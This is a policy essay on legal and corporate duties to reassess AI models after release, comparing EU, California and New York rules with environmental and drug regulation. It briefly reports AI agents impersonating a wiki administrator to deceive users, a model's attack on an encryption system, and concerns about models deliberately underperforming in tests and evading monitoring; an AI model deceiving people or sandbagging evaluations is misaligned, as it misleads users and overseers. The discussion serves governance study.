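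The comparison is weakest on who causes the effects. A dam has one operator and a fixed set of gates, whereas a model may have millions of users, some of whom deliberately try to make it do new things. The drivers in Utah are a closer parallel, because they were numerous and independent, and their vehicles were improving. But one driver's better vehicle did not improve everyone else's, while a single published scaffold can make every copy of a model more capable within days. Criminals also hide the uses they find, so monitoring may record nothing even when it is aimed at the right kind of harm.

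The new template from the US Council on Environmental Quality defines effects in a way that is especially unsuitable for AI, because it leaves out those that "would need to be initiated by a third party". For an AI model, this would exclude the effects of most of the scaffolds, fine-tuning and larger budgets that make pre-deployment assessment unreliable. The limit may be reasonable for a railway that serves oil wells, since another agency can regulate the wells.

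Environmental timescales do not suit AI either. The biologists wrote their memorandum in February 1985, the Corps answered it in January 1986, and the Supreme Court ruled in May 1989. The dispute over Elk Creek still mattered after four years, but an AI model could have gone through several generations of scaffolds in that time. Five years would be far too long to rely on an AI assessment. One completed in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, would only now be expiring.

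AI developers have a considerable advantage over the Corps, which could not rerun 1979 without Lost Creek Dam to see whether the salmon would have survived. A developer that has kept a model's weights can repeat an old test exactly, then change only the scaffold or the budget and measure the difference. Such tests can establish why a score rose far more easily than biologists can establish why fish died, but they don't measure how often people use the capability to cause harm.

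Independent checking is a problem in both fields. The Corps was building the dam whose effects it had to judge, much as an AI developer judges a model it wants to sell. In *Marsh*, the Corps' reasons were at least on the record, and both the judges and the groups that had sued could read its answer to the memorandum and the outside experts' criticisms. If a developer keeps both its tests and its reasons confidential, outsiders cannot tell a careful decision not to reassess from a failure to look.

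## What current AI rules require after release

In *Marsh*, the Corps of Engineers had to examine new evidence but did not have to look for any. The European Union goes further in its AI code of practice, expecting developers to keep monitoring a model after release and to reassess it if what they learn undermines their reasons for releasing it. State laws in California and New York concentrate on the release of new or modified models and on serious incidents. Neither category covers a dangerous capability that someone discovers months after release, before it has hurt anyone.

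### The rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

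The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides more in its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, as the chapter's chairs explain in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must still comply with Article 55 and convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

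California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revised version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

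Both states also require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and penalise them for breaking them. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has since changed some of its thresholds.

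### Events that call for a new assessment

Under the EU's Code, a provider writes a Model Report before release. The report must justify the provider's view that the risks are acceptable, state the safety margin, and describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. If the provider later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report, though it can reuse the parts that are still sound.

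The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, a larger inference budget, changes in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and better methods of evaluation. These cover nearly every kind of late discovery. For example, if an outsider built a scaffold that made a model much better at network attacks, that would undermine the case for ordinary safeguards, even if the weights had not changed.

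If the provider wants to add such a scaffold to its own product, it must finish the new assessment before users receive it. If an outsider publishes the scaffold, the provider only has to act within a reasonable time, which the Code does not specify in days. Between full assessments, the provider runs what the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes as "lighter-touch model evaluations" at suitable trigger points that it chooses itself, which can be dates or changes in user access, tools or computation.

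For its most capable models, a provider must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This deadline is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But the Code exempts a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last report. If capability means whatever a model can do under achievable conditions, a new scaffold only reveals capabilities the model already had. A provider could therefore claim the exemption for any model with the same weights and tools, which would remove the deadline where it is most useful. The wording leaves room for this argument, although the Commission would have a good reply, since the Code lists better evaluation methods as a reason to update.

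California's trigger is narrower. Under SB 53, according to a California Legislature analysis, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A scaffold that someone else publishes is not a version of the model, so it doesn't require a new report. Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries might alert the state to a late discovery, but only if the company made the discovery in its own work. New York's law has almost the same two requirements.

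OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples include allowing users to fine-tune the model and releasing the weights. Google DeepMind's framework provides for revising a model's safety case after deployment, using further red-teaming and changes to the threat model.

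Two of the companies once had a more specific trigger for testing again. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the company had not trained a larger model. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed to test again after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Google later replaced this with a more general aim of evaluating its strongest models regularly.

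Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers the models that exist on a chosen date, which was 15 July for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model, with a short section on the others. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment at each release. A periodic report returns to old models even when there is no new one, but a 186-page report on everything may contain very little about a model that people have been experimenting with for a year.

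### When someone else modifies the model

Article 55 places its duties on the provider, so it matters who counts as the provider once other people change the model. The Commission answered this question in its July 2025 guidelines. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidelines also use training computation to decide what counts as a general-purpose model, with a threshold of 10²³ operations.

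For modifications, let *C* be the computation used to train the original model and *m* the computation used to modify it. The person who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if

*m* > *C* / 3.

If they can't find out *C* and the original is a model with systemic risk, they use 10²⁵ instead, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The guidelines describe the one-third test as indicative, so it is not a rigid rule.

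Suppose a company starts with an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The company then uses 3 × 10²³ operations to fine-tune the model to find and exploit software flaws. The result is far better at hacking than anything its original developer tested.

| Change | Training computation | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scaffold | None | 0% | No |
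| Fine-tuning for hacking | 3 × 10²³ | 0.5% | No |
| A very large retraining | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

The company would have to use about 67 times as much computation for fine-tuning before it counted as a provider under the test. If it didn't know how much computation the original developer had used, its fine-tuning would still be only one-eleventh of the fallback threshold. This is realistic, because the fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Scaffolds and larger inference budgets don't count, because they involve no training.

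Such a high threshold makes sense partly because thousands of people fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and it would be unreasonable to demand a systemic risk assessment from each of them. A company can also calculate in advance how much computation a modification will use, but it can't know how capable the modified model will be until it tests it. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the criterion at first.

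But computation is a poor measure of danger in this case. With a hosted model, the gap may not matter much, because the original provider runs the fine-tuning service, can see what customers are doing, and still has a duty to reassess. With an open-weight model, the original provider keeps that duty but cannot control the copies people have downloaded. The person who made the dangerous version could choose not to publish it, but has no duty under Article 55 to assess it. Criminals would ignore such a duty, but many of the legitimate companies and researchers who publish fine-tuned models would probably comply.

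California's law is less clear on this point. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model could therefore arguably count as a frontier developer. The additional duties for large developers would apply to it only if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

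### How hard developers have to look

The EU's Code requires elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art". Evaluators have to match the effort realistic attackers could make and the scaffolds and tools ordinary users are likely to have. The Code mentions adjusting the inference budget, improving prompts and fine-tuning the model as ways to do this. Evaluators also have to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

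The Code's "state of the art" standard rises as methods improve, so a test that met it in January may not meet it in June. The standard is also hard to apply because competent evaluators can disagree about when to stop testing. The Code doesn't specify an inference budget, so one laboratory could stop at 5 million tokens and another at 500 million, and both could call their work state of the art.

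A more serious weakness is that the lighter tests between full assessments do not have to meet the standard. A provider could run an automated test with last year's scaffold, see no change in the score and conclude that it need not look further, even though the test would miss any gains from new scaffolds.

The Code partly compensates by requiring a safety margin. When a provider decides how much capability is acceptable, it must leave room for improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the evaluators underestimated the model. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the provider.

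Providers also have to conduct "appropriate" monitoring once a model is on the market. They can choose from a list of methods that includes bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and online forums for new uses. They must give independent researchers free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as another that has already passed. This monitoring requirement comes closer than any of the other rules to a duty to search for late discoveries. A provider that followed it conscientiously would learn of most published scaffolds fairly quickly, but not of those attackers keep secret.

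Neither state law sets a standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part. It could meet this requirement by running a single weak test and describing it honestly. A stricter standard applies only if the developer has written one into its own framework.

OpenAI's framework describes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available and at the highest settings. It also treats any one-time result as a lower limit on what people may later do with the model. Under its own framework, Google DeepMind aims to equip models with scaffolds and other additions that users are likely to build. Both frameworks describe good practice reasonably well, but an outsider couldn't use either to judge how much effort is enough.

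### What developers must report, and when

The deadlines for reporting incidents are much more precise than those for reassessment. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm under the EU's Code. The table adds the other deadlines and compares them with those in the state laws. In the two states, most of these events must be reported only if they meet the legal definition of a "critical safety incident".

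| Event | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Other serious harm to people, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
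| New dangerous capability, no harm yet | Updated Model Report in a reasonable time | None | None |

New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from gaining time by delaying its determination.

Most categories of critical safety incident in the states' definition require harm. They cover injury or death resulting from the theft or alteration of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if no harm results.

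Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK would not have been a critical safety incident under this definition, because it harmed nobody. Anthropic could probably have kept the discovery to itself without breaking California's law.

An incident that came to light in September 2026 shows how narrow the definition is. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. On 26 May, they began to impersonate one of its administrators, in one case using an account name with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Moody writes that OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for months before disclosing it. But the agents deceived the website's users, not their developer, and Moody mentions no injuries, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident to California. The delay is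 therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI broke the law, though it does suggest that companies do not always volunteer such information.

Much of what companies report will stay confidential. New York's new oversight office will publish only anonymous, combined figures on incidents, starting in January 2028. In the EU, companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office, and the Code requires them to publish at most a summary.

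### What must follow from a bad result

Under the EU's Code, a provider that finds a model's risk unacceptable must take steps to bring it back to an acceptable level, then assess the model again. The same applies if the risk is likely to become unacceptable soon. Depending on the case, the provider may have to add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model. For an open-weight model, withdrawal can only mean that the provider stops offering the download.

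Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that it left out several requirements of the earlier bill SB 1047, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a released model does not have to withdraw it unless its own framework requires that. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York, it will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size would not worry a company with billions in revenue, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

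The states' approach depends heavily on what the frameworks promise. The critic Nathan Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin also objects to a second, weaker document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If this is the document the company must legally follow, the stricter promises in its policy may not be enforceable in court.

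Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. This argument has some merit, because late discoveries are hard to plan for. A fixed rule written in 2024 might require a pause over a minor finding and no action on a serious one. But discretion is least reliable when a company is making a lot of money from the model it would have to restrict. The need for flexibility also doesn't explain why a legally binding framework should be weaker than a voluntary one. A company could commit to applying a remedy and still keep the freedom to choose which one.

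### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best public evidence on how well any of this works comes from reviews by METR. The most relevant is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), which examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

The METR researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

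METR's review was fairly light. Its researchers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

The basis for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low mainly because a model can't do much damage, then discovering that it can do more removes the main reason for confidence. An invented calculation makes this clearer. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model can carry out some catastrophic act, a 20% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail if it tried. The overall risk is

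0.02 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

If someone then publishes a scaffold and the evaluators raise the first figure from 2% to 60%, the risk rises 30-fold to 6%, even though nothing else has changed. The same discovery would weaken the argument much less if Anthropic had strong evidence that its models would almost never try, or that its safeguards would almost never fail, but METR found the company's evidence on these points inadequate.

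Among earlier reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the limited capabilities of the models it covered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a serious incident or a dramatic demonstration of a new capability. This is reasonable evidence because many people were trying to get more out of the model, but it is weaker for skills that few people look for, such as the skill Mythos Preview used to attack HAWK.

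Tests are becoming weaker support for this kind of argument. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit from those tasks alone. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success. It also based this judgment on a little information from Anthropic and on the trend in earlier models, which a sudden jump in abilities could break.

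### Compliance on paper and in practice

Outsiders can check fairly easily that a framework or a transparency report exists, but judging whether a developer has correctly applied its own threshold is much harder. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research and development. The company concluded in August that it had not crossed this threshold. A second METR review from the autumn, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

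The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in tone. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, small choices of method can keep a company below it without anyone being dishonest.

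METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it discloses that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing them might speed up what the threshold is meant to warn about. But without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement on whether Anthropic applied its own policy correctly.

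In a few documented cases, a company has reassessed models it had already released. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, describes the clearest one. Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. It then raised its rating of the risk that people would use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low". The rating rose because Anthropic had learned that a safeguard was weaker than it had believed, not because the models had become more capable.

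For Opus 4.6, evidence from after the release supported a claim of safety better than the evidence Anthropic had originally offered. Anthropic's February report had rated the risk of the model automating research and development as very low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not support this rating. One problem was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests after the release and the absence of public reports of such automation suggested that the model was incapable of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

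Neither case began with a user finding a way to make a model do more. The nearest example followed December's cryptographic discoveries, when Anthropic and OpenAI decided to add safeguards to models already on sale. But those discoveries came from unreleased models, and the companies' statement did not mention any legal duty to reassess. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand proof that signatories are updating their Model Reports. Those reports are confidential, so the public can't see whether a capability discovered after release has ever led to an update.

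## How duties to reassess could be structured

The EU's Code of Practice lets providers choose most of the triggers for reassessment and largely decide how much effort to put into it. A firmer duty would have to specify what triggers a reassessment, who carries it out, how thorough it must be, and what they must do about a bad result. Drug regulators faced similar questions long before AI developers did, because trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every side effect.

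### What drug regulators find after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. At least one of these affected 71 of the drugs (32%), and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

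Because the researchers began with a complete list of approvals, they know how many drugs had no such event. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI models. In their data, late discoveries rarely led to withdrawal. Of the 123 events, 3 were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications.

Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on fewer and shorter trials, and among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events, so speed alone doesn't explain this pattern. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first. This figure is not comparable with the 32% from Downing and colleagues, because it includes lesser label changes that they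 did not count.

Both studies count the regulator's actions rather than harm. The Hospitalist reported that Dr Ross, one of the 2017 study's researchers, took the safety communications as a sign that the FDA was monitoring new drugs well. An agency that never looked for problems would have recorded no events. A rise in late discoveries about AI models could likewise mean that monitoring had improved.

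AI regulators could keep a public register of released models, with the date and result of every later assessment, which would show how often reassessment finds something new. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA's power to require further studies from a company after approval, and AI regulators could be given a similar power. They could also reassess a model sooner if its developer had tested it in a hurry.

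Other parts of drug safety would not transfer well to AI. A patient who falls ill usually sees a doctor, who can report it, but a criminal who finds a new use for a model does not report it. Withdrawing a drug stops the supply, while copies of an open-weight model keep working after the developer removes the download. An AI developer may also release several generations of models in 4.2 years.

### What should set off a reassessment

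The simplest trigger for reassessment is a calendar date, which works even if nobody has noticed a problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy a score of 0% for evaluation frequency, because it promises evaluations on an "ongoing basis" without saying how often. The paper recommends tying the frequency both to a fixed period and to growth in training computation. Only the fixed period would trigger reassessment of a released model whose weights stay the same.

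If reviews are six months apart, however, a dangerous scaffold that could appear at any time will go unexamined for three months on average. Most reviews will also find nothing, so developers will be tempted to treat them as a formality. It would help to base the interval on the safety margin, so that a developer checks a model 10 points below the threshold much sooner than one 40 points below it.

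A newly published enhancement is a more direct trigger. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch GitHub, social media, research papers and the leaderboards of agent benchmarks, and reassess deployed models when new techniques emerge. New scaffolds appear constantly and most add little, so a developer could run a quick test only if an enhancement raised a comparable model's benchmark score by, say, ten points, and a full assessment only if the quick test showed a gain on a dangerous task. This would still miss any scaffold that its inventor kept secret, which is a good reason to keep scheduled reassessments as well.

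Cheaper inference lets more people afford an attack. If a test stops at 50 million tokens because that costs $60, and the price then falls tenfold, the same $60 buys 500 million tokens. Prices change too often for every cut to trigger a new test, but a rule could require one whenever the price has fallen to a quarter of its level at the previous test.

A duty to reassess is easier to apply when a provider widens access to a model, for example by opening it to the public after a trial with selected partners or by allowing users to fine-tune it. The provider makes the change, so it can finish the assessment first.

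Outside findings are also valuable, because researchers and users try things that the developer did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that public incident databases can reveal problems that a provider's own monitoring misses. But a developer may receive hundreds of exaggerated claims. A fair rule would require it to investigate any report that named the model version, the scaffold and the budget and included a record of the attempts. In *Marsh*, the Corps of Engineers had to consider the evidence it received. This rule would require the same of developers, and the other triggers would also require them to look for evidence themselves.

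Suppose a developer offers ten models, worries about 20 dangerous tasks, and sees 30 notable scaffolds a year. Testing every combination would take 6,000 quick tests. At five attempts per test and $60 per attempt, the computation would cost $1.8 million a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, but many smaller ones could not. Open-ended searches like the $100,000 one that found the attack on HAWK would have to be much rarer.

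### Who should carry it out

The developer is the natural default for the duty to reassess. It has versions of the model that seldom refuse requests, records of earlier tests and, for a hosted model, the power to change the service. But it profits from the model and may know little about what other companies have built with it. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the Partnership on AI, find that app developers generate much of the data on real use but may be unable to share it because of privacy rules and competition. They also warn that, without agreed responsibilities, each organisation can blame another.

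Goemans and colleagues argue that when a company builds a product far more capable than the model inside it, that company is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility, especially if the product is for coding, cybersecurity or AI research. It is difficult to pick out these few companies from the many that make language apps and customer service agents. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Williams and colleagues, who would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the model's original developer before regulating these companies directly. A narrow duty seems reasonable even now. For example, any company that sells a system for finding software flaws could be required to test it for misuse before each major release. This duty would not cover hobbyists who publish scaffolds for free, so the model's developer would still have to test those scaffolds.

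Cloud hosts rent out the computers on which people run models, including open-weight ones. They usually can't judge a model's capabilities, but they may be able to notice misuse. Goemans and colleagues discuss checking customers' identities, scanning targeted parts of their activity for misuse, and looking for unusual spikes in computation. They think these methods would work best together. A host might inspect particular logs only if a classifier had flagged dangerous content, computation had spiked, and the customer had no verified reason for the work.

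Even this limited monitoring raises serious privacy problems. Critics have argued that identity checks conflict with privacy law, and customers with confidential work may not accept any scanning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for more research on how to balance privacy against techniques that trace an output to a particular model. Most of a reassessment needs no personal data, because a developer can download a public scaffold and test it without reading anyone's conversations. Privacy becomes a problem mainly when someone wants to know whether criminals are already using the scaffold.

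Hosts could also take on the less intrusive duty of disclosing when they change a model or the software around it. *Silent Updates* (2026) scores developers and hosts on such disclosure, and cites a 2025 transparency index in which disclosure after deployment was one of the weakest areas. If hosts don't disclose changes, an outside tester may not know whether a new result comes from a new scaffold or an unannounced update.

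Public evaluators, such as AISI, have less reason than developers to avoid bad news. They can also test open-weight models whose developers have closed down or are abroad. They don't have the staff to reassess every model, and they often depend on developers for access. But they could test a random sample of released models every year, including models that hadn't met any trigger for reassessment. Together with the register, the results could be used to estimate how many unexpected capabilities developers were missing.

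### How hard they should look

Goemans and colleagues describe a standard that some developers increasingly use: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This is more practical than a duty to find everything a model could ever do, which would be impossible to meet. The actor, resources and timespan depend on the threat model. For cyberattacks, a developer might choose a criminal group with three skilled engineers, $100,000 for computing, six months, and access to everything published by the date of the test.

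This gives the testers a stopping point. Three engineers working for 26 weeks put in 78 person-weeks, so a red team of 20 could match their effort in about four weeks. The match is imperfect because some ideas take time to develop however many people work on them, and because the criminals can also use new techniques that appear during the six months. The developer therefore still needs to leave a margin for those techniques.

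Even a generous budget doesn't help if the testers don't think to test for the relevant capability. The attack on HAWK was within the invented group's means, but a test to this standard would still have missed it if the testers hadn't thought to include encryption research.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that rules about a company's internal procedures can turn into box-ticking. Under a badly written duty, a developer could comply by running last year's scaffold every six months and recording no change. A public evaluator could discourage this with a positive control, a system already known to have a particular capability. If the developer's routine test failed to detect that capability, the developer could not rely on the test to clear a released model.

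### The incentive not to look

Developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one may mean restricting a profitable model. Pratt and Tanjaya describe a similar problem with disclosure, since publishing information about a model's effects can lead to legal and market scrutiny.

A rough calculation shows how large a penalty might have to be. Suppose restricting a model would cost its developer $50 million, and there is a 30% chance that an outsider would later discover a capability the developer had avoided finding. If money were the only consideration, looking would pay only if

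0.3 × penalty > $50 million,

so the penalty would have to exceed about $167 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which could have to pay $300 million.

Regulators could raise the chance of discovery by testing models at random and paying outsiders for findings. If the chance rose to 90%, a penalty of about $56 million would be enough. They could also treat honest reports leniently. A developer that promptly reported its own finding might get time to fix the problem without a penalty, while one that failed to run the required test would be liable for whatever the test would have found.

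### What should follow from a bad result

The response should depend partly on how easily the developer can reverse it. If a quick test suggests that a hosted model has passed a threshold, the developer can temporarily limit long unattended runs or restrict the riskiest uses to verified customers. It can then run a full test, add safeguards, and test again with them on. Withdrawal makes sense if the safeguards fail or if the possible harm is too severe to wait for these steps.

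Restrictions also hurt legitimate users, including defenders who rely on the same model to find flaws in their own software. Almost three weeks passed between the government directive that restricted Fable 5 and the model's return to users worldwide. A sensible rule would therefore let a temporary restriction expire unless the provider or regulator gives reasons for renewing it.

Warning defenders is often the most useful step, but the warning may also help attackers. The software industry already handles this problem through responsible disclosure, in which a researcher tells a program's maker about a flaw and typically waits 90 days before publishing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) draws the same comparison and notes that responsible disclosure of a model's capabilities need not mean announcing them immediately.

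However, the 90-day period may be out of date. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that attackers once needed days or weeks to turn a published patch into a working attack and can now do it in hours. A developer could instead give the details immediately to affected software makers and a public evaluator, and tell the public only that it had reassessed the model and what restrictions it had added. It could publish the details once enough users had installed the fix. If the scaffold is already public, withholding its details achieves little, and the main question is whether to reveal which models it works best on.

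### Keeping the release decision open

All these responses are easier if the developer has not yet given everyone full access. Staged release makes a model available to progressively larger groups. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work on release options, from hosted access, which a developer can revoke, to fully open release. It proposes that regulators run access tiers based on users' purposes, such as learning or frontier research.

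One reason to stage a release is to give defenders a head start. Landolt and colleagues model this as a game in which a laboratory decides how long to withhold a new model from attackers after giving it to defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it.

Their estimates for Mythos Preview imply that an attacker with the model would need about seven weeks on average to build an exploit, and a defender with it about ten weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Opus 4.6 would need nearly twelve weeks, which makes the race roughly even. In their main example, the best head start of 168 days lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Giving both sides a better model at the same time mainly leads to more attacks.

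The direction of this result is plausible, but the number of days is not a sound basis for policy. The estimates came from five expert roles played by a single language model, and the game assumes that attackers have to wait for the laboratory's release. Riegler and colleagues cite an AISI evaluation from 30 April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, in which another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. A head start can still be useful. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

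Staged release helps with late discoveries mainly by letting outsiders experiment while the provider can still respond. This works only if the early users resemble the later ones. A few large software companies are unlikely to try everything that thousands of hobbyists will, so the provider should also invite some independent scaffold builders, and perhaps pay for the best results.

A time-limited authorisation to offer a model expires unless it is renewed. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes a version of this for drugs, a conditional authorisation that lasts one year, is renewable, and obliges the company to meet specific conditions. An AI regulator could authorise a hosted model for six months and require a test run within the previous 30 days for each renewal. The regulator would then always have another decision to make, whereas in *Norton* the duty to supplement ended because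 no federal action remained.

However, renewal can become a formality. European drugs with conditional authorisation take much longer than a year on average to get standard authorisation, so regulators often have to renew on incomplete evidence. Authorisation would also give a government continuing power over which models people may use. The United States may already be moving in that direction. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for AI models as de facto licensing and reports that the administration had not published it as of 13 October. Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished framework deals well with capabilities discovered after release. A developer could get some of the benefit of renewal without a licence by putting an expiry date on its own safety case.

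### One scaffold and two models

An invented case shows how these choices fit together. Two developers release equally capable models, one hosted and one open-weight. Each model completes a simulated network attack in 4 of 20 attempts, below the threshold of 10 that both developers have set. Seven months later, a programmer publishes a scaffold that raises both models' true success rate from 20% to 60%.

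Reviews every six months would not be enough. Both models would pass at month six, and nobody would have to look again until month 12. If the developers also watch for new scaffolds, events might go as follows:

| Time after publication | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | The provider runs a quick test, and three of five attempts succeed | The developer gets the same result |
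| Day 3 | It limits long unattended runs to verified security staff | It alerts cloud hosts and a public evaluator |
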